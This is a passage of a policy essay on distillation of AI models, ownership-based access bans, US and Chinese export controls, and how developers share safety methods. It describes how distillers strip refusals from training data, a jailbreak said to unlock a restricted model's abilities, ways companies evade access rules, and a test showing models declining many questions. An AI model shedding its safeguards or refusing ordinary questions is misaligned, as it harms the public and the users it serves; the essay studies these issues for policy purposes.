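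Some researchers have tried altering a model's visible reasoning so that student models learn less from it. These defences look considerably weaker when tests allow the student's training to adapt to them. A defence that only delays a competitor by six months can still be useful, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. RAND's argument is a stronger objection to the hope of stopping distillation altogether than to the case for slowing it down.

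Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that efforts against distillation should favour measures, such as helping companies monitor misuse, that also help with other threats. The effort would then be worthwhile even if distillation turned out to matter less than developers believe.

### Whether learning from outputs is ordinary competition

Companies in most industries study their competitors' products, and trade secret law allows this. Many AI companies also appear to learn from each other's models. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally did this to one another. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to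 generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights under a permissive licence, so this differs from using false accounts to query a closed model.

The developers also built their models on other people's work. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. That is around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026). Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and the company says its use of them is fair. Sokhansanj argues that economic power would be concentrated in a few companies if developers could learn from everyone else's work but stop others from learning from their models.

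Before the settlement, the judge in the authors' case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, held that training on legitimately obtained books was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The same distinction would suit distillation. A company could learn from answers it had obtained honestly, and the law could still punish it for stealing accounts. The comparison does not settle the legal question, though, because an AI customer's contract may forbid training, and a book buyer normally signs no such contract.

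The best argument for the developers is that weak rights discourage invention, as Arrow observed. In the simple licensing model described earlier, hosted access was still profitable with a recovery rate of only 0.2. If distillation raised the chance of copying from 10% to 25%, that profit would fall to zero, and the developer might stop offering the model to the public.

Developers have generally not responded that way. They continue to sell access to most of their best models, which suggests they expect to earn more from customers than they lose to distillers, or that withholding a model would cost them too much business. So far they have mainly responded by hiding their models' reasoning, checking customers' identities and excluding some countries. Stronger legal protection might lead them to relax some of these restrictions, but current evidence does not show that they need it to keep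 investing.

### Why safeguards may not carry over

Developers also object to distillation on safety grounds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that distillation can copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures.

Some safeguards are outside the model. A hosted service may use one classifier to block dangerous requests and another to check the answers, while staff look for suspicious accounts. Training a student model on the answers does not copy any of these systems.

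Other safeguards are in the teacher's weights, such as its trained tendency to refuse certain requests. The student can learn this tendency only from examples that show it. If a distiller asks 100,000 programming questions and gets a helpful answer to each, the training data will contain no refusals. If the teacher refuses a request, the distiller can delete that example.

Harmless answers can teach a student model dangerous skills. OpenAI gives the example of defensive cybersecurity, where finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. A student trained on the teacher's defensive work might help with an attack even if the teacher would refuse. Anthropic adds that if the distiller publishes the student's weights, the capability can spread beyond any government's control.

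This explains how safeguards could disappear, but not how often they do. The student's owner can add refusals and filters, and a student may learn some caution from the teacher's answers. OpenAI's study compared cyber capability and did not report whether the students kept the teacher's safeguards. Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test this directly and check whether existing open-weight models already have the same dangerous capabilities.

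The risk also depends on whether the distillation is authorised. Google could make safety tests a condition of Apple's permission to train on Gemini's outputs, but a developer cannot set such a condition for a company that copies its model in secret.

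## Refusing access by country and by owner

A developer can enforce a ban on distillation only after it notices the copying, but it can refuse to sell to some customers from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse customers in mainland China. Their policies differ on Chinese-owned companies in other countries, especially Singapore, where several of China's largest technology companies have subsidiaries.

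### Anthropic's ownership rule

Before September 2025, Anthropic's terms barred customers in certain countries, but Chinese companies could buy access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation controlled, through its ownership, from a country where Claude is not available, wherever the organisation operates. This includes entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. The 50% test is an example, so a smaller stake can also be enough if it brings control. The Decoder notes that the ban also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud company.

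Suppose an invented company called Jade has its headquarters in Beijing and has stakes in five companies in Singapore, which are also invented.

| Company in Singapore | Owners | Result under Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Jade 60%, local investors 40% | Barred, because Jade owns more than 50% |
| Lantern | Harbour 60%, its founders 40% | Barred, because Jade controls Harbour and Harbour controls Lantern |
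| Orchard | Jade 30%, another Beijing company 25%, local investors 45% | Probably barred, because Chinese companies own 55% between them |
| Quay | Jade 50%, an American company 50% | Depends on whether Jade has control, for example through a casting vote |
| Terrace | Jade 20%, local investors 80%, but Jade appoints most of the board | Probably barred, because Jade has control |

Jade's share of Lantern's profits is 60% of 60%, or 36%, which is below the threshold. Anthropic does not explain whether it multiplies stakes in this way to work out what a company owns "indirectly". The method makes no difference here, because Jade can outvote Harbour's other shareholders and Harbour can outvote Lantern's.

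Anthropic's main reason for the rule is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that staff find these demands hard to resist wherever they work. It also fears that subsidiaries could use Claude to build military applications, distil it to improve their parents' models, or compete with American and allied technology companies. An Anthropic executive estimated that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

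Anthropic enforces the rule through its terms for business customers, which incorporate its policy on supported regions and require customers to help it verify who they are. Anthropic can therefore suspend a customer because of who owns it, without going to court. California law governs the contract with a customer in Singapore, and an arbitrator in San Francisco hears most disputes.

### Sales to Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore

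OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories it serves and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used elsewhere. It does not publish an ownership threshold like Anthropic's.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it links to the Chinese military, though Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. The list restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Export law did not stop American developers from selling AI services to the subsidiaries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, treats the legality of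 the sales as the main problem.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its models in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* quotes OpenAI as adding that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". In June, OpenAI had suspended users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and had reported the matter to the US government. OpenAI could say this shows that its monitoring worked, though a critic could reply that it caught the users only after they had collected answers that OpenAI can't take back.

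Google said that its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. It argued that geographical restrictions alone cannot stop distillation, because sophisticated users get around them.

| Developer | What it checks | Chinese-owned company in Singapore | Customer in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Location, ownership and control | Refused | Refused |
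| OpenAI | Location, then whether it can monitor the customer | Sometimes accepted | Refused |
| Google | Location, then compliance with its terms | Accepted | Accepted |

Developers have commercial reasons to want customers in Singapore. OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with the Singapore government in May. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened applied AI labs there and that Tencent has increased its investment. A developer that adopts an ownership rule gives up some of the customers that make the city attractive.

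A developer's partner may also restrict access less than the developer does. In 2024, OpenAI did not offer its models in China, but Chinese businesses could use them through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which a local joint venture operated. Liu and Osawa confirmed this with three customers for *OpenAI's China Ban Doesn't Apply to Microsoft's Azure China*. Microsoft had its own rights from OpenAI to sell the models, so OpenAI's refusal did not bind Microsoft's customers.

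### Why strong local law did not settle the matter

Anthropic would accept a locally owned software company in Singapore but refuse a Tencent subsidiary there, even though both would have the same courts nearby and sign the same contract under California law. The strength of Singapore's intellectual property law cannot explain the refusal, because the same law applies to both companies. Anthropic even offers to store data and run Claude within Singapore, according to its *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*.

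The law of the parent company's country might still matter. A subsidiary could collect Claude's answers in Singapore and send them to engineers in China, where Anthropic might struggle to recover its loss. Although Chinese trade secret law is in some ways more favorable to owners than American law, it is unclear how a foreign AI developer would fare under it.

Weak law would also be a poor reason to refuse hosted access altogether, because hosted access stayed profitable under weak law in the simple licensing model described earlier. Refusing the customer would make sense only if copying were more than two and a half times as likely, or as costly, as in that example. Anthropic must therefore expect more copying from these customers than from others, or care about harm beyond its own lost sales.

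OpenAI's choice of countries is even harder to explain by legal protection. Its *Supported countries and territories* includes Afghanistan, Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo, while the Atlantic Council reports that the company restricts access in Hong Kong. Most lawyers would rather enforce a trade secret in Hong Kong than in Afghanistan. Smith's finding that weak patents reduced American exports only where imitation was a real threat partly supports the legal explanation, since few companies in Chad could train a competitor to GPT-6. But then access depends mainly on the customer's ability to copy, and only secondarily on the law.

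A state's power to compel disclosure fits Anthropic's rule much better, because the rule is based on who owns a company, and the owner's government can give the owner orders. This reason would be strongest if Anthropic licensed its weights. Beijing cannot order a subsidiary to hand over weights it never received, though it could demand the subsidiary's prompts and Claude's answers, or order the subsidiary to use Claude on a military project.

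OpenAI is also concerned with security, but it judges customers by whether it can supervise them. Google relies on a contractual ban on distillation, which is the closest of the three approaches to protecting intellectual property. The companies differ partly over who should bear the risk of a mistake. A harmless Chinese-owned company loses access under Anthropic's rule, while OpenAI and Google may discover too late that a customer was harmful.

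### American controls on weights and affiliates

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule directly controlling the export of weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, under an export classification called 4E091. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts.

The rule exempted published weights, so a developer might have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign partner but not to post the same model online for everyone. The officials who wrote the rule included this exemption because they judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks at the time. They also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since an adversary would have no reason to steal them. The rule did not address hosted queries like those from the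 Singapore subsidiaries.

A second measure, the Affiliates Rule, would extend the export restrictions of the Commerce Department's Entity List to foreign companies that are 50% or more owned by listed parties. The department adopted the rule in September 2025. Traditionally, the restrictions have not applied to a listed company's subsidiary unless it was on the list too.

The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule differs in its details from Anthropic's rule, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* shows. If Jade and the other Beijing company were both on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would apply to Harbour, Lantern and Orchard. It would also apply to Quay, because a stake of exactly 50% is enough. It would not apply to Terrace, because the government's test considers ownership and not control. Anthropic could therefore refuse a company that the Commerce Department would accept.

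The department suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 and has extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the United States agreed to the suspension in return for China suspending export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The department can bring the rule back without further notice.

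Even then, the rule might not stop the sales in Singapore. It extends restrictions from the Entity List and certain other lists, but not from the 1260H list, which includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The government would also have to treat answering a query as an export. The Atlantic Council suggests expanding the rule as a starting point for controlling access to frontier models.

### The order of June 2026

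On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most advanced model and was especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. The order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

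Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. A developer usually knows where a customer has an account and who pays the bill, but not the citizenship of every employee who uses the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

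The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that a trusted partner had told officials it could use the jailbreak to give Fable the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It also said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.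 It argued that no developer could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that exporting either model no longer required a licence. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Business Standard reported that Mythos 5 remained restricted to certain partners. Since Lutnick's letter covered both models, Anthropic probably set any remaining limits itself.

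Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

Intellectual property played no visible part in any of this. For more than two weeks, an American developer could not sell to a willing customer in London, even though it had a valid contract and British courts to enforce it.

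### China's draft controls

China, usually discussed in this debate as a recipient of American technology, proposed controls on more of its own technology exports on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. It would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

By ChinaTalk's reading, a large model needs an export licence if it meets any one of three tests:

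| Test | How it would apply |
|---|---|
| Trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | To no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026; the largest had used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | To four recent models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| Among the world's top ten | Potentially to many models, because the ranking can be for usage, safety or a single skill |

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports a further condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", a term Chinese regulators define broadly. The licence requirement would cover weights, source code, architecture and methods for making training more efficient. Running a covered model on machines overseas would also count as an export, though a Chinese company that owned the machines could qualify for an automatic licence.

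China's draft export rules would exempt technology that is already public, as the withdrawn American rule did. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. New open-source exports would qualify for simpler procedures, so the draft would not obviously end the release of Chinese open-weight models. A consultant quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) also cautions that an export control is usually not a ban.

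Some of the measures took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it sells or licenses any of the listed technologies abroad, or lets a foreign entity take control of them. The registration form also covers exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and to code that a company shares within its own corporate group. An export rule can apply to a foreign affiliate because the technology still leaves the country, even though internalisation theory treats affiliates as relatively safe recipients.

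Under the draft's provision on foreign control, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore, as Manus did, would still need a Chinese licence. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review forced the companies to reverse the deal. Like Anthropic, Beijing does not accept that incorporating in Singapore separates a company from China.

The Chinese government distinguishes less sharply between intellectual property and security than American officials usually do. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, President Xi Jinping said that "intellectual property protection weighs on national security". The commerce ministry publicly justifies the draft mainly as a way to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* repeats the ministry's assurance that the draft targets no particular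 country, but also describes the aim as stopping core technologies from flowing out. Export control here serves part of the purpose of trade secret law, but it lets the state stop a transfer before it happens, whereas the owner of a secret normally has to sue afterwards.

### Evasion, cost and protectionism

Companies have found ways around Anthropic's rule. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) says that Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance reimbursed engineers who bought personal subscriptions and connected through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's cloud. These practices reportedly broke no American or Chinese law, but they did breach Anthropic's terms. Anthropic now checks signs such as the time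 zone on a user's computer and tries to shut down services that relay requests through overseas accounts.

The Atlantic Council expects companies to keep evading restrictions on access to AI models, based on its research into spyware companies. When one country tightened its export controls, these companies set up subsidiaries in another. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council concludes that governments should require AI resellers and large customers to disclose their real owners, and should track the people behind restricted companies when they move to new ones.

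The ownership rule can still be useful even though some people evade it. ByteDance's engineers can write code with personal accounts, but the company would take a considerable risk by building a product for millions of people on access that Anthropic might cut off the next day. The rule is less useful against large-scale distillation. Someone already using thousands of false identities will also lie about who owns their company, so the companies most likely to lose access are those that answer honestly.

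The harm to legitimate users is a serious objection to refusing access by owner. Suppose Tencent bought 51% of a Singapore game studio that used Claude to write dialogue. The studio would lose access even if its staff, products and customers stayed the same. Anthropic answers that the staff's intentions do not matter if a government can give their owner orders. This justifies caution but does not show that every such customer is dangerous. Anthropic could review low-risk companies individually, as OpenAI seems to do, though it would have to pay for the reviews and would sometimes get them wrong.

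The June order harmed a much larger group, because American customers, as well as the foreigners it was meant to exclude, lost access to the models. It may also have helped Chinese competitors. Shares in Knowledge Atlas, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, rose more than 30% the following Monday, according to Fortune (2026). The company had just released a new open-weight model, so the shutdown was not the only possible cause. But the company told potential customers that some frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable", as had just happened. Users who have downloaded a model's weights do not face this risk.

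Critics also suspect protectionism, and Anthropic gives them some support by listing competition with American companies among its reasons for the ownership rule. But the rule costs Anthropic sales that its American rivals can pick up, which makes it less likely that Anthropic adopted it to protect its own business. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the government to deny the most advanced models to companies based in China wherever they seek access. Such a law would remove the advantage that OpenAI and Google now gain by selling to customers Anthropic refuses.

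Business Standard says that most past trade restrictions imposed in the name of security were really economic, but that AI may be different, because China has gained influence by spreading cheap models and would not restrict them lightly. This is weak evidence that the security concern is real. ChinaTalk describes the export catalogue as a source of leverage over other countries, and Beijing could want AI to provide that leverage whether or not it considers the models dangerous. Washington also suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for access to rare earths, which suggests that governments will give up a security control for a large enough concession.

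## Sharing safety methods with rivals and the public

AI developers charge for their models but give away many of their safety methods. They share other methods only with selected competitors and keep some secret. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document describing how Claude should behave, which it calls a constitution, and waived its copyright in it. Anyone in China may copy the constitution, even though Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to Chinese-controlled companies.

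### When copying helps the owner

A company normally loses when a competitor copies its secret. It may also gain if the secret is a safety method, because an accident at one AI company could drive customers away from the others and lead to new rules for the whole industry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious accident at a competitor would cost a developer $2 billion, and that sharing a safety method would cut the yearly chance of one from 5% to 4%. Sharing is worth $20 million a year to the developer, which should give the method away if doing so doesn't improve competitors' products. If the method does improve them and costs the developer $100 million in sales, the developer will keep it to itself. Sharing might still be better for society. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage in total, the same reduction in risk is worth $1 billion a year.

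A developer could charge competitors for a safety method, but some would then go without it, and the developer benefits from making competitors safer only if they use the method. An exclusive legal right is therefore worth less for a safety method than for most other technology.

Many safety methods also improve products. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for the kinds of answer that people prefer. Safety tests can have the same effect. To measure the most a model can do, testers look for ways to get its best work. They found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

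Disclosure can also expose a weakness. A published jailbreak helps competitors repair their models, but until they do, it also helps attackers.

### What developers publish

Anthropic released Claude's constitution under CC0, a Creative Commons dedication that lets anyone use the text for any purpose without asking. People wrote most of the text, so it is the kind of work that copyright protects best. The release does not include the data or code that Anthropic uses to train Claude to follow the constitution, so a competitor can copy the aims but must work out the training for itself.

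Developers and governments also publish tools for testing models. In Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, one AI model holds simulated conversations with the model being tested to see whether it will deceive or flatter a user, and another model scores the transcripts. The British government's AI Security Institute publishes a testing platform called Inspect. Bucknall and colleagues report that an international network of such institutes used Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the company Moonshot AI) in a pilot exercise.

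In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight safeguard models, gpt-oss-safeguard, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The operator of a service writes a policy, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons, and the model decides whether a message breaks it. Because the policy is part of the input, the operator can change it without retraining the model. An attacker can also download the model and practise evading it in private, but may not know the operator's policy.

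Google DeepMind has become more cautious about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, based on current and former researchers, that the company held back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months. One person said it had stopped research that showed Gemini to be less capable or less safe than competing models. The company had also reportedly blocked a paper on flaws in ChatGPT, in case it looked like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to Google DeepMind replied that it routinely publishes work on security flaws. The accounts are anonymous and the embargo was not aimed at safety research, but the accounts suggest that reputation and competition both affect what the company publishes.

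| How widely the developer shares it | Examples |
|---|---|
| With everyone | Anthropic's constitution and Petri; OpenAI's safeguard models |
| With selected competitors | Collections of jailbreaks; information about attackers; test questions on dangerous biology |
| With nobody, at least for a time | Papers that Google DeepMind considers strategic; the raw reasoning traces of OpenAI's models |

### Testing each other's models

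In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that they would not interfere with the tests.

In one OpenAI test of how often models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but o3 behaved at least as well as Claude on many of Anthropic's tests.

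Neither company had to hand over weights, because each could test the other's models through hosted access. They exchanged knowledge of the models' weaknesses and some idea of how each company looks for them. Unlike an independent tester, each had a commercial reason to find fault with the other's models, but because both published their findings, each also had to expect the other to respond.

For the exercise, the companies had to set aside their usual suspicion of each other. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but told Wired that OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests and comparing models. A developer can easily make this distinction in a contract, because it can see the tester's queries and withdraw access if the tester starts using the model for something else.

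### What Frontier Model Forum members share

The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a way to exchange information that is too dangerous to publish. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 they announced a voluntary agreement. It covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

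- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to gain access to a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help someone develop a biological weapon.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. They include detecting threats, building tests, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. A member may also train its model on artificial examples that address a known safety gap.

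This works much like a licence restricted to one field. The Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property, and a duty of confidence would let a member share a trade secret without losing legal protection for it. But the restriction is hard to police, because an engineer who learns how another company closed a safety gap may see how to use the same method to improve a product. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment in an online discussion, points out that outsiders cannot check how members enforce the restriction because the full agreement is not public. It also suggests that company lawyers may approve sharing sensitive research with other developers when they would not approve publishing it.

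By February 2026, members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for questions about biology and cybersecurity that could be asked for harmless or harmful purposes. In May the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but this is weak evidence because the Forum was assessing its own programme and gave no figures or examples of specific fixes.

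*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an outside assessment, scored 16 companies on promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including a promise to share information about risks. The Forum's six members ranked highest, each scoring at least 60%, while the average for all 16 companies was 53%. This doesn't show that membership makes a company safer, because the scores reflect only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, before the Forum's agreement, and companies earned some points for belonging to a forum that shares information.

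Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the Forum, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The Forum plans to extend the exchange to other frontier developers. A small developer that has not heard about a jailbreak may take longer to fix the flaw, and attackers need only one capable model that still has it.

### Warnings about distillation

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to warn each other about unauthorised distillation. OpenAI confirmed this, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times version of the article.

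The companies borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where businesses regularly share details of attacks. If one developer recognises a distiller that has spread its queries among several services, it can tell the others what to look for. Just Security cites a CNAS list of useful signs: account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts.

A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and identical texts always produce identical hashes. Two developers can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt, without showing each other what their customers wrote. With an ordinary hash, changing one word of the text produces a completely different code. Hashes are therefore useful against a distiller who sends the same prompts everywhere, but patterns of behaviour are probably better against one who carefully varies the wording. The companies have not said which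 of these signs they exchange.

The exchange seems quite limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June 2026 that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", because of antitrust law. A joint response could raise more serious antitrust problems than a warning. If all three companies agreed to ban the same customer, for example, that customer might call it a boycott.

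### Antitrust law and proposals to change it

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Just Security warns that public safety arguments tend to do badly under this test because they don't concern competition.

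Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. Sharing a jailbreak or a sign of an attack resembles exchanging cybersecurity information, which American antitrust agencies said in 2014 was generally acceptable. Discussing when to release a model, how capable to make it or how much to spend on training is much riskier, because companies compete on these decisions.

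Even the safer kind of sharing can be slow to arrange. In December 2024, the Justice Department and FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They began an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 with *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. Just Security reports that company lawyers are therefore unwilling to let researchers contact their counterparts directly.

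Officials from both parties doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any developer that has a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse.

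These officials were responding mostly to a broader request than permission to share jailbreaks. AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The fear of lawsuits has some basis, though. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit accusing leading developers of coordinating to slow progress. Agency guidance could influence a judge in such a case but could not prevent a private plaintiff from suing.

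A bill introduced in July 2026 would go further than guidance. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

| | Exchanging information or assistance | Jointly delaying or limiting a model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Almost entirely to address a listed security risk | Almost entirely to reduce a listed security risk |
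| Notice | None | Written notice to the Justice Department beforehand |
| Limits on recipients | Must use what they receive for security and have internal controls against other uses | The same, for any information or assistance they receive |
| Explicit exclusions | Price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts, and sharing prices or costs | None in the text |

The listed risks include theft or distillation by an adversary such as China, help with weapons, and a serious loss of human control over an AI system. "Assistance" includes software, data and staff, so a developer could lend a competitor a safety tool or an engineer. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove it acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose.

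The weakest part of the bill is its treatment of joint delays. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the public could not see the notice. A court could stop a delay if the government showed that the delay was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Otherwise, the case would depend on whether the companies could prove that they had acted almost entirely for security, which is hard for a court to judge when a delay is also profitable for them. The bill's protection for exchanging information is narrower and easier to defend.

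Just Security's article supports the bill, which the article's authors helped develop through the Law Reform Institute. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters. The article also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries limit cooperation. Antitrust law cannot explain why a developer withholds a safety method from everyone, because a company that publishes a method on its own makes no agreement with anyone.

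Some developers are planning to cooperate more closely without waiting for Congress. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Shared standards could spread good methods to developers without large safety teams. They could also exclude competitors, as AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* argues, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when another company's model passes it.

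### Models of shared safety knowledge

Sharing a safety method does not necessarily make AI safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies choose between safety and performance. A new safety method lets a company build an equally capable system at less risk or a more capable system at the same risk, and competition pushes it toward the more capable system. People may similarly respond to seat belts by driving faster, but drivers are not usually competing with rivals who have just received the same protection.

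The outcome of sharing a safety method depends on whether anything besides accident risk limits performance. In this invented example, each unit of performance adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident without the new method, and no developer can afford performance above 14. The cautious developer raises performance until the risk reaches 10%, while the careless one always builds the most capable system it can afford.

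| Shared method | Cautious developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Performance 10, risk 10% | Performance 14, risk 14% |
| Cuts risk by a fifth | Performance 12.5, risk 10% | Performance 14, risk 11.2% |
| Cuts risk by half | Performance 14, risk 7% | Performance 14, risk 7% |

The smaller improvement doesn't make the cautious developer safer, because that developer uses the whole gain for performance. It helps the careless developer, which was already at the performance limit. The larger improvement helps both, because the cautious developer reaches the limit before using up the gain. Modeling Cooperation also concludes that small safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not very concerned about safety. In some versions of the model, a new method even increases the total risk, but only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

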